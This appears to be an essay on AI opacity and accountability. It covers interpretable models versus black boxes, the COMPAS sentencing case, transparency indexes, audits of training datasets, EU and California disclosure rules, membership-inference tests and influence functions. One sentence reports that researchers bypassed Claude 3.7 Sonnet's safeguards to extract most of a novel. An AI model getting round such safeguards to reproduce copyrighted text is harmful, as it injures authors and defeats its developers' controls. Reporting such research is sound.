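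The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Kroll treats even complexity as a choice, and he points to aviation, where complicated systems still have strong safety guarantees. But engineers in such fields start from properties they can state in advance, such as that a pilot's control always moves the right surface of the plane. Sculley and colleagues pointed out that developers turn to machine learning when they cannot state the desired behaviour that way. The bank is responsible for choosing its network, but that does not mean anyone there understands what the network does.

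Kroll calls a bad outcome malpractice only if the people in control could have avoided it by acting more responsibly. He conceded that what counts as responsible enough was "almost entirely unexplored". In 2021 he partly answered this question with an account of what makes a system traceable.

### Systems without a specified purpose

Kroll's argument is hardest to apply to general-purpose language models, which customers use to draft letters, write software or summarise medical notes. Nobody specified how Claude 3.5 Haiku should add two numbers, so Ameisen and colleagues had to work out its method after it was trained.

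The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, provides some evidence on how far developers can say what they built. Foundation models are large models that others adapt to many uses, and the index scores their developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven companies listed the abilities they had optimised for in post-training. Others listed their models' abilities without making clear whether they had built them in on purpose. Twelve published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.

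These figures measure disclosure, and a company may know more than it publishes. All 13 companies published the uses they permit and prohibit. This is a crude judgement of fitness, because it rules out some uses without showing that anyone tested the model for the rest. That leaves validation to customers such as the bank. The bank can run the model on its own past applications, but published test scores will help it less, because no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Six companies published no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so the bank might also struggle to confirm that it is still using the model it validated.

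On Kroll's view, a bank should not use a model for lending if it cannot validate the model for that purpose. General-purpose models give no reason to abandon that conclusion, but they do undermine his claim that whoever judges a system fit for use supplies an understanding of its outcomes. The developer does not know about the loans, and the bank does not know how the developer made the model, so perhaps neither understands the outcomes.

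### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin, who worked on the manhole program, went further and argued that organisations should not choose an opaque model for important decisions in the first place. She defined a black box as a model that is either too complicated for a person to understand or proprietary. An interpretable model is limited to a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms.

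She spends much of her paper arguing against the popular remedy of keeping the black box and explaining it with a simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model matched the original in every case, the bank could use it instead. A model that matches in 90% of cases gives the wrong explanation for the other 10%. Even where the two models agree, they may have relied on different facts about the applicant.

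Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models must be less accurate. Her best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 items of information. Rudin set it against a model produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS produced a model that predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant

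- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences,

and otherwise predicts none. It was about as accurate as COMPAS.

Rudin helped to develop CORELS, and the comparison covers one county and an outcome that is hard to predict. Both models get roughly one case in three wrong. In this setting, the additional items gave COMPAS no measurable gain in accuracy. Rudin expects similar results elsewhere because a dataset often permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, probably including at least one that people can read. This is plausible, but it has to be tested on each new dataset. Readable rules can still be unfair. The list above uses age and sex, though a defendant can see that and object to it.

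She proposed two policies. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

Her argument applies to a bank considering a language model for processing loan applications. The forms already contain named facts such as income and debts, and a short table of points might predict repayment just as well. The milder policy would require the bank to test this. Drafting a letter or answering questions about a contract is different, because the input is free text and no readable model of comparable ability exists. Rudin's case also extends beyond tables of figures, since she described an image classifier that explains its labels by showing similar parts of training pictures, but nobody has an equivalent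 that can replace a large language model.

Her objection to after-the-fact explanations does extend to language models. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but the parallel paths they had traced inside the model work quite differently.

A bank could also use a language model to extract the applicant's income from the payslips, and then use a table of points to make the decision. The extraction would stay opaque, but anyone could compare the extracted figure with the payslip.

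### Four cases

Secrecy is the source of whatever opacity would disappear if a system's maker handed over everything to a capable expert, and scale is the source of whatever would remain. Lack of skill affects all four cases below, since few defendants or borrowers could use the material themselves.

| Case | What secrecy hides | What scale would still hide after full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* | How the tool weighs a defendant's answers | Probably little |
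| Closed model behind an interface | Weights, code and data, and often even the model's size | Why the weights produce a given output |
| Open-weight model with undisclosed data | Training data and usually the training code | Why the weights produce a given output, and which data shaped it |
| Fully open model | Little, if the release is complete | Why the weights produce a given output, and which data shaped it |

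Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated how it weighted the factors in its scores as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the company calculated it.

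The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. In Creel's terms, he could inspect the data used in the run but not the algorithm or the code. The court barred judges from relying on the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required the reports to warn them that the weighting is secret. It did not order Northpointe to disclose the weighting, although disclosure is the remedy for this kind of opacity.

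Outsiders had meanwhile learned something about COMPAS without the formula. Kroll cites a 2016 review by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. He adds that this disparity follows mathematically from different arrest rates combined with the requirement that a score mean the same for everyone. Let *p* be the share of a group that the police arrest again, *v* the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and *c* the share of those arrested again whom the tool had rated high-risk. Then the share of the remaining people whom it wrongly rates high-risk is

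*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

Suppose *v* = *c* = 0.6 for two groups of 1,000 people. If the police rearrest 500 people in the first group, the tool wrongly rates 200 of the other 500 as high-risk, or 40%. If they rearrest 300 in the second group, it wrongly rates 120 of the other 700 as high-risk, or 17%. Reading the formula for the score would not have revealed this disparity, because it also depends on arrest rates in the population. Loomis could not have learned from ProPublica's figures why his own score was high.

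Secrecy extends even to basic facts about a closed model that users can reach only through an interface, such as one a bank pays to query. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI met none of the criteria for disclosing basic information about a model, such as its size and architecture. Disclosure would let an expert begin the kind of work that Lindsey and colleagues did on Haiku, but the results would have the same gaps.

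Publishing the weights lets anyone with the skill do that work, but it does not oblige a company to be open about anything else. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, although both release their weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta each met only one of the five criteria on the properties of their training data, the one about its size.

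K2 Horizon, a set of six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, is a recent candidate for the fully open case. *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM based on the university's own statements, lists weights, code, training data and methodology as part of the release. The largest model has 375 billion weights, more than 200,000 times as many as the bank's network, so its scale remains a very large problem for an expert even with full disclosure. The right to reproduce a model is also most useful to those who can afford to do so. IBM told the index that one of its models, with about 8 billion weights, had cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pre-training run.

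### How much of the opacity is secrecy

The index also gives a rough idea of how much of the missing information companies could publish if they wished. Its 34 "upstream" criteria concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and code. IBM met all 34. The other 12 companies met about seven on average, and Midjourney and Mistral met none. Since IBM met them all, technical impossibility is a poor explanation for the gap, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of it to "organizational choice". They suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may regard their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. According to Stanford CRFM, companies that sell mainly to other businesses met around five times as many upstream criteria as the rest.

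The estimate has weaknesses. IBM's model was comparatively small, and a larger developer might find some questions harder to answer. The team also gave credit to companies that explained why they lacked information or named a contract forbidding them to reveal it, so a company could meet a criterion without making the information public. The team asked for only the five largest data sources of each type.

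The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This is only limited evidence of growing secrecy, because the team also replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made others stricter, and only 7 companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Still, some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

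None of the 100 questions covers why a model produced a particular output, so a company could meet every criterion and still be unable to explain a single refusal.

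## Why large datasets resist inspection and what documentation recovers

A dataset seems easier to inspect than a model because a person can read its examples, but this is practical only if the dataset is small enough. A clerk who spent a minute on each of the bank's 200,000 past loans would finish in less than two working years. The text used to train a large language model is far longer. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that such models process, the text contains about 11 trillion words, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need roughly 85,000 years to read it.

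Size is only one reason large datasets are hard to inspect. A document may have no record of where it came from, either because the collector never noted the source or because later processing removed the note. Software can search a dataset that is too large to read, but it cannot restore a source that nobody recorded. Most developers of large models also keep their training data to themselves, so few outsiders can examine any of it.

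### Sampling and searching

Auditors can estimate how common a type of content is in a dataset without reading all of it. Several have tried this on data from LAION, a non-profit that built LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion captioned images from the web. Developers used LAION-5B to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared the rate of hateful text in captions from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, with the rate in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset. They drew 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets and ran them through a program that separately estimates the probability that a text is hateful, targeted at a group or aggressive. At least one of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5 for 0.298% of the captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344% of those from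 the larger one. With 16 million captions in total, the margins of error were at most 0.006 percentage points, so chance does not explain the difference.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse, but LAION had also relaxed the filter that checks whether a caption matches its picture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The absolute rates also depend on the program used to detect hate. It gave a 90% probability of hate to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers might call merely partisan. The paper's evidence better supports its warning that auditors cannot simply extrapolate from an earlier dataset to a later one. Extrapolating from the rate in LAION-400M would give at most 7.1 million hateful captions in LAION-2B-en, whereas the direct estimate was 7.9 to 8.6 million.

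Sampling also fails for rare material. If 1,000 of 5.8 billion images are illegal, a random sample of 100,000 has less than a 2% chance of including even one. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, therefore used perceptual hashing to look for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. This method computes a short fingerprint from each image and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, so researchers can find matches without looking at the pictures. Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, could not inspect suspicious images by eye because most US institutions may not lawfully view them, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

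404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, about a third of them confirmed. The true number is probably higher because, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers examined only part of the dataset, and checking against a list of known images cannot find new ones.

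LAION withdrew its datasets in December 2023, saying it wanted to make sure they were safe (Fortune, 2023). Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had by then been discussing at least some of the images in online forums for months. In August 2024, LAION put a cleaned version of LAION-5B back online with thousands of links removed. This protects later users of the index but does not change models already trained or copies already downloaded. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training. Nobody could check that from LAION's index alone, because the index does not show which images a developer kept.

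Well-chosen searches can answer other questions about a dataset. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools that count features of a text collection and find every document containing a given phrase. They applied the tools to ten collections totalling more than 35 terabytes, using one powerful machine for the counting and a cluster of machines for the search index. About half the documents in LAION-2B-en, and about half in the large text collection RedPajama, were exact duplicates of others. The researchers estimated that the largest collection, mC4-en, contained 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers, although only about two-thirds of the phone numbers they checked by hand were real.

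Elazar and colleagues also looked for benchmark questions, which spoil a test if the model has seen them during training. They counted a document as a match if it contained all the inputs of a test question. Of 82 test sets, 67 did not appear in any of the four collections they searched, but RedPajama contained all of one test set and more than half of several others. Because the data was published, they could measure as outsiders the kind of overlap that companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index did not disclose.

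An auditor with access can still answer specific questions about a dataset too large to read, but doing so takes substantial resources. Birhane and colleagues needed 6.2 terabytes of storage just to download LAION-2B-en, and they observe that assembling such datasets takes fewer resources than auditing them.

### Lost origins and discarded history

An auditor who finds a text in a dataset may still not know who wrote it, who collected it or on what terms. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to recover this information for 1,858 datasets in 44 collections. Developers use these datasets in post-training, for instance to teach a model to follow instructions. The team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers searched for a licence from the creators that covered the data itself rather than the accompanying code.

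Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, 66% of the licences that the team analysed were in a different category of permitted use from the one the creators had chosen, often a more permissive one. A developer who relied on such a label might have trained a commercial product on data released only for research.

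The team's search reduced the share of datasets without a licence to about 30%. Much of the missing information therefore still existed in a paper or a code repository, but had become separated from the data. Mahari and colleagues attribute this to repackaging. The widely used Flan collection combines 450 datasets, so a developer who downloads it may treat it as a single source. Even a correct licence does not settle who owns the material, because a dataset's creators may have had no rights to the text they gathered.

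Developers also discard history on purpose, in steps that improve the data. They reduce web pages to plain text, remove pages that look like junk, delete duplicates, cut long documents into pieces and shuffle the result. If a newspaper article also appears on an aggregator's site, removing duplicates may keep only the aggregator's copy. The newspaper's text then stays in the dataset, but its web address disappears from the list of sources. Elazar and colleagues could analyse web addresses for only five of the ten collections they studied, because the others did not include them.

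Processing sometimes leaves clues in the data. Nearly 1% of the documents in the collection The Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long, a pattern that Elazar and colleagues traced to a set of truncated mathematics problems. But investigators cannot count on finding such clues, and the only reliable remedy is to record each processing step as it happens.

Text generated by other models adds another step to a dataset's history, because its content derives from whatever the model that generated it learned. It also has no author to ask. Mahari and colleagues mention WizardCoder, a coding model that its makers licensed for commercial use although they had trained it on OpenAI data whose terms did not permit this.

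### What a datasheet records

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the one a manufacturer supplies with an electronic component. The creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

A good datasheet for the bank's 200,000 loans would show that the data leaves out people the bank refused, because the bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. This gap would not be obvious from reading the records. The missing people may include many with debts like the applicant's. Although the datasheet would not explain the applicant's score, an ombudsman who read it could question the score's basis by asking how the bank knows that people with such debts fail to repay.

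Dataset creators fill in such forms unevenly. Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards, Hugging Face's shorter equivalent of datasheets, in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the popular group, the section on what to consider before using the data made up only 2.1% of the text. Counting completed sections also does not show whether the answers in them were true.

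Datasheets also suit small, curated datasets better than web-scale ones. Elazar and colleagues note that some standard questions, such as whether each example has a label, make little sense for a web crawl. They add that developers usually describe how they made such collections but not what they contain. Creators cannot describe contents they have never examined, so a useful datasheet for a web crawl has to include the results of automated searches. Mahari and colleagues' tool provides some of this information by generating summaries of the sources, languages and licences in a chosen set of datasets.

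### Disclosure under the EU's template and California's AB 2013

Datasheets are voluntary, but in the EU, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers select one of three broad ranges for the amount of text, images and other material, name the large public datasets they used, and describe their web crawling, user data and synthetic data. They must also list the top 10% of crawled domains by volume of content. Small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

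The Commission limited what developers must disclose in order to protect trade secrets. Developers need not give the exact mix of sources or list individual works. For licensed data, they report little beyond the kinds of content, and they name other private datasets only if already publicly known. A photographer whose small website falls outside the top 10% must rely on the developer to answer a request voluntarily. The EU's AI Office can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not check whether a developer used a particular work.

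These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For these older models, the European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a developer to explain in its summary that certain information is missing because it is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve.

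Most large developers waited until they faced enforcement to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The search did find four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled the template. The researchers graded all five against 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model family, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Microsoft's document got a D and an F. In reply to a question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

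Blankvoort and Pandit belong to the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the count. The lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* in August 2026. By late 2026, its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, contained 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Small open projects ranked highest. Every graded OpenAI summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's and Meta's did no better. The lab also listed 46 models that in its preliminary judgement needed a summary but for which it could find none. Several were Granite models from IBM, the company most open about training inputs in the transparency index.

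The grades measure how well a developer completed the template, not how much an outsider can learn about the data. Bria, an image company that trains only on licensed pictures, scored highly partly because the template requires so little information about licensed data. The grades are also not legal findings, although the lab cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

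OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) illustrates the grades C+ and D+ for one of the strongest models on the market.

| Template field | OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens, the highest range |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with no version given |
| Most relevant crawled domains | Kinds of site, such as research repositories and government resources, but no names |
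| Private datasets from third parties | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawler | GPTBot |
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Models used to make synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed others |

A newspaper can use one of these entries to instruct GPTBot not to visit its site again, but it cannot find out whether its past articles went into the model. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages published in dated editions, and OpenAI did not say which edition it used, though doing so would have taken only a few words. The AI Accountability Lab points out that anyone who knew the edition could look up which pages it contains.

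California took a similar approach with its law AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the law requires a high-level summary of the training datasets for any generative AI system made available since January 2022. The summary must cover 12 categories of information, including the data's sources, the dates of collection, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic described the data broadly, without details of specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

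xAI sued to have the law struck down. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend it during the case, but Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he did not decide whether it is constitutional. He held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI has appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), an article from a privacy professionals' association.

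### Testing from outside whether a model saw a text

A newspaper that gets no answer from the developer might try to get one from the model. In a membership test, an outsider uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version rests on the fact that training makes the model better at predicting the texts it has seen. For a text of *T* tokens, the tester calculates the average loss

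*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. The loss is low if the model found the text easy to predict. If *L* falls below a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the text was in the training set.

A text can be easy to predict for reasons other than having been in the training data. A weather report full of stock phrases has a low loss even in a model that wasn't trained on it, and a difficult poem may have a high loss in a model that was. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried to correct for this by looking only at the least probable words in each text. They reasoned that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model gives a very low probability.

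They tested the method on Wikipedia articles, using old articles as texts the models had seen and articles about events from 2023 onwards as texts they could not have seen. The method seemed to work, as did several others on similar tests. But old and new articles differ in ways unrelated to training, such as the dates they mention. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr sorted the texts in eight published test collections into seen and unseen without using any model. They sometimes relied on little more than dates or telltale words, and still did better than the best membership tests.

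Duan, Suri and colleagues tested models trained on The Pile in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). The Pile's creators had set aside a random portion of the data, so the texts used in training and those left out came from the same sources and period. Under these conditions, most tests of whether a text was in the training data performed barely better than guessing. One reason is that developers typically train a model on each text only once or a few times, among billions of others, so a single text leaves little trace.

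The most thorough recent attempt, by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a method that needs much more computing power. They trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, then checked which group's losses the target model's loss more closely resembled. This method beat guessing on models with up to a billion weights. Under realistic training conditions, however, it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that, given one text the model saw and one it did not, the test picks the right one 7 times in 10. Verdicts on individual texts often changed with random variation in training. A newspaper could not train reference models for GPT-6 Astra in any case, since it has neither the data nor the computing power.

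Even with a better score, to prove in court that a model was trained on an article, the newspaper would have to show how rarely the test wrongly flags a model that wasn't. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that nobody can estimate this error rate for a large model, because there is no otherwise identical model trained without the article.

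The newspaper can avoid this problem by planning ahead. Suppose it writes 1,000 random versions of a meaningless sentence, publishes one at random and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it measures the model's loss on all of them. If the developer never used the published version, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the test's false-positive rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. But the newspaper must have planted the sentence before the crawl, the developer must not have filtered it out, and the model must have learned it well enough for the difference to show. The newspaper also needs the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

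The other strong form of evidence comes from getting the model to reproduce a long passage. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without a bypass. A model could not write most of a novel by coincidence, so the text must have been in the training data in some form. The result does not show whether the developer took it from a bookseller, a pirate library or quotations on fan sites.

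Failure to extract text from a model is only weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data. GPT-4.1 yielded only 4% of the same book before refusing to continue, but a refusal doesn't show what the developer trained it on. Famous books are also the easiest to extract because many copies appear online. Someone who wrote an obscure book would usually be unable to extract any of it, even if the developer had trained on the whole text.

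### The inspection in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

A court can order a developer to open its data to inspection, although neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires this. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. Its complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from those articles. The examples showed that some articles had been in the training data, but the newspaper's lawyers needed to search the data to find out how many there were and which datasets contained them.

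In the autumn of 2024, under the supervision of the federal court in New York, OpenAI let lawyers and experts for the *Times* and the *Daily News*, which had brought a related case, search its training data on two virtual machines. The data was no longer withheld from them, but its size remained a problem. In a November letter to the court, the lawyers reported that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month.

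The letter also reported that on 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results that the newspapers' team had stored on one of the machines. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested, and the lawyers wrote that they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers said that they therefore could not use the recovered data to work out where the newspapers' articles had gone into OpenAI's models, and that their experts had to redo a week's work.

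## Tracing an output back to its training data

A newspaper that finds its articles in a developer's training data has shown that they went into the model, but not that they contributed to a particular answer. Showing that requires tracing the answer back to the training data. This can mean finding the training documents that contain the same words as the answer, or finding the training examples that caused the model to produce those words.

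A training document can match an output's wording without being needed to produce it. Thousands of documents may contain the sentence "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair", and a model might produce it even if its developer had left out any one of them. A document can also influence an output without sharing any of its wording. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that translated a short English text about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. One of the training texts that an estimate of causes ranked as influential was about a pop star's career, with a Chinese translation after each English sentence. It had nothing to do with dogs, but it could have helped the model learn to translate.

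### Finding the same words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, so anyone can compare the models' answers with it. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that makes this comparison within seconds. For the largest OLMo model, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The speed comes from an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list would be *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*. To find "nan", a program can check the middle of the list, see which half could contain a match, and repeat with that half. Even with trillions of tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

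Given an answer from the model, OLMoTrace then works as follows:

1. From each starting point in the answer, it finds the longest stretch that also occurs word for word in the training data. It drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one and keeps the rest, called maximal spans. A span may not cut a word in half or run on past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the spans with the longest and most unusual wording, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data and prefers the smallest products.
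3. It fetches up to ten passages that contain each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, by how closely they match the user's question and the model's answer.

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which need the most computing, on 98 conversations. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer. They also used a language model to judge the top-ranked documents, and it rated 63% of them as relevant to the conversation.

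In one test, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that contained the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat such a match as a cause of the answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. A writer also can't conclude much if her own work is missing from the list, because the tool shows only ten randomly chosen passages for a common span.

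Exact matching also fails when a model changes a few words, which is common in code. Suppose a public program contains the line `if monthly_debt > 0.45 * monthly_income` and a model writes `if debts > 0.45 * salary`. A programmer would see the same rule in both, but the longest exact match is only `> 0.45 *`.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested how well search methods find the source of code after names in it have been changed. They took fragments from a pool of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some recurring names with random strings, and checked how high each method ranked the original. A method scored 100 for ranking the original first, 50 for second, 33 for third and so on. On fragments of 60 tokens, or about six lines, OLMoTrace's method averaged 44.3 and their own tool 89.6. OLMoTrace's method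 looks for exact matches, which a changed name breaks in two. Their tool uses a neural network to pick the 100 most similar pieces of code, then compares short overlapping strings of characters from each with the fragment, so a new name changes only the strings that contain it. On fragments of just 7 tokens, which rarely include a changed name, OLMoTrace's method scored higher, at 26.1 to 10.5.

A script made these changes, so the scores do not measure how well either method would trace code written by a model. The pool was also tiny compared with the billions of files in some training sets. Gurioli and colleagues left out code with added, deleted or rewritten statements because it might derive from many sources. They stress that their tool finds candidate sources and does not establish that the model memorised them or that anyone committed plagiarism.

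### Retraining as the test of causation

Researchers usually define the effect of a training example by asking what would have happened without it. To find out directly, a developer trains the model again on the same data minus that example, changes nothing else, and compares the two models. Let *f*(*D*) be a number that describes the output of interest from a model trained on the dataset *D*, such as the model's loss on a false sentence. The effect of removing the example *z* is then

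*f*(*D* without *z*) − *f*(*D*)

To test whether a training example encouraged a model to produce a false sentence, developers can retrain the model without that example and measure the loss on the sentence. If the loss rises, the retrained model assigns the sentence a lower probability, so the example had encouraged it. Testing every example this way requires a new training run for each one, which is too expensive for a large language model. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

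The derivation starts from the assumption that training has found the weights *θ* with the lowest average loss on the *n* examples. Now let one example *z* count slightly more, by an amount *ε*. Training would then have to minimise

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*) + *ε* *L*(*z*, *θ*)

where *L* is the loss on one example. Setting *ε* = −1/*n* removes *z* altogether. At the lowest point, the slope of this expression is zero in every direction, and it must stay zero as *ε* changes. That condition determines how fast the best weights move:

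d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) lists how the loss on *z* changes with each weight. *H*, the Hessian, is a table that describes how sharply the average loss curves around its lowest point. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the weights in place and *z* can move them only a little. Multiplying by the gradient of *f* turns the movement of the weights into a change in the output, and multiplying by −1/*n* gives the estimate for removing *z*:

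estimated change in *f* = (1/*n*) ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

The smallest useful case is a model with one weight that learns the mean of 2, 4 and 9. If the loss on each number is ½(*θ* − *z*)², the average loss is lowest at *θ* = 5. For the number 9, the gradient is 5 − 9 = −4. The curvature is 1, so d*θ*/d*ε* = 4. Removing the 9 means setting *ε* = −1/3, and the estimate for the new mean is

5 − 4/3 ≈ 3.67

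The mean of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimate correctly predicts a fall, but of 1.33 instead of 2.

The estimate falls short because it extends a straight line from the current model, while the true answer follows a curve, 5 + 4*ε*/(1 + *ε*). For the mean of *n* numbers, the true change from removing one is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the estimate, so with 200,000 numbers the error would be negligible. Removing a large share of the data brings the error back. If a third of the 200,000 numbers are removed, the estimate is again only two-thirds of the true change.

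### Why the gap remains in large networks

For a neural network, the estimate stays inaccurate even with more data, because the assumptions behind the formula fail. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. In some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, so the Hessian has no usable inverse. Researchers often repair this by adding a penalty for moving away from the current weights. Barez and colleagues explain that the estimate then describes how the finished model would change if one example counted slightly more or less while the model's other predictions stayed close to their current values. A court that asks what would have happened if the developer had never used an article needs to know something different, which is how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without the article from the start.

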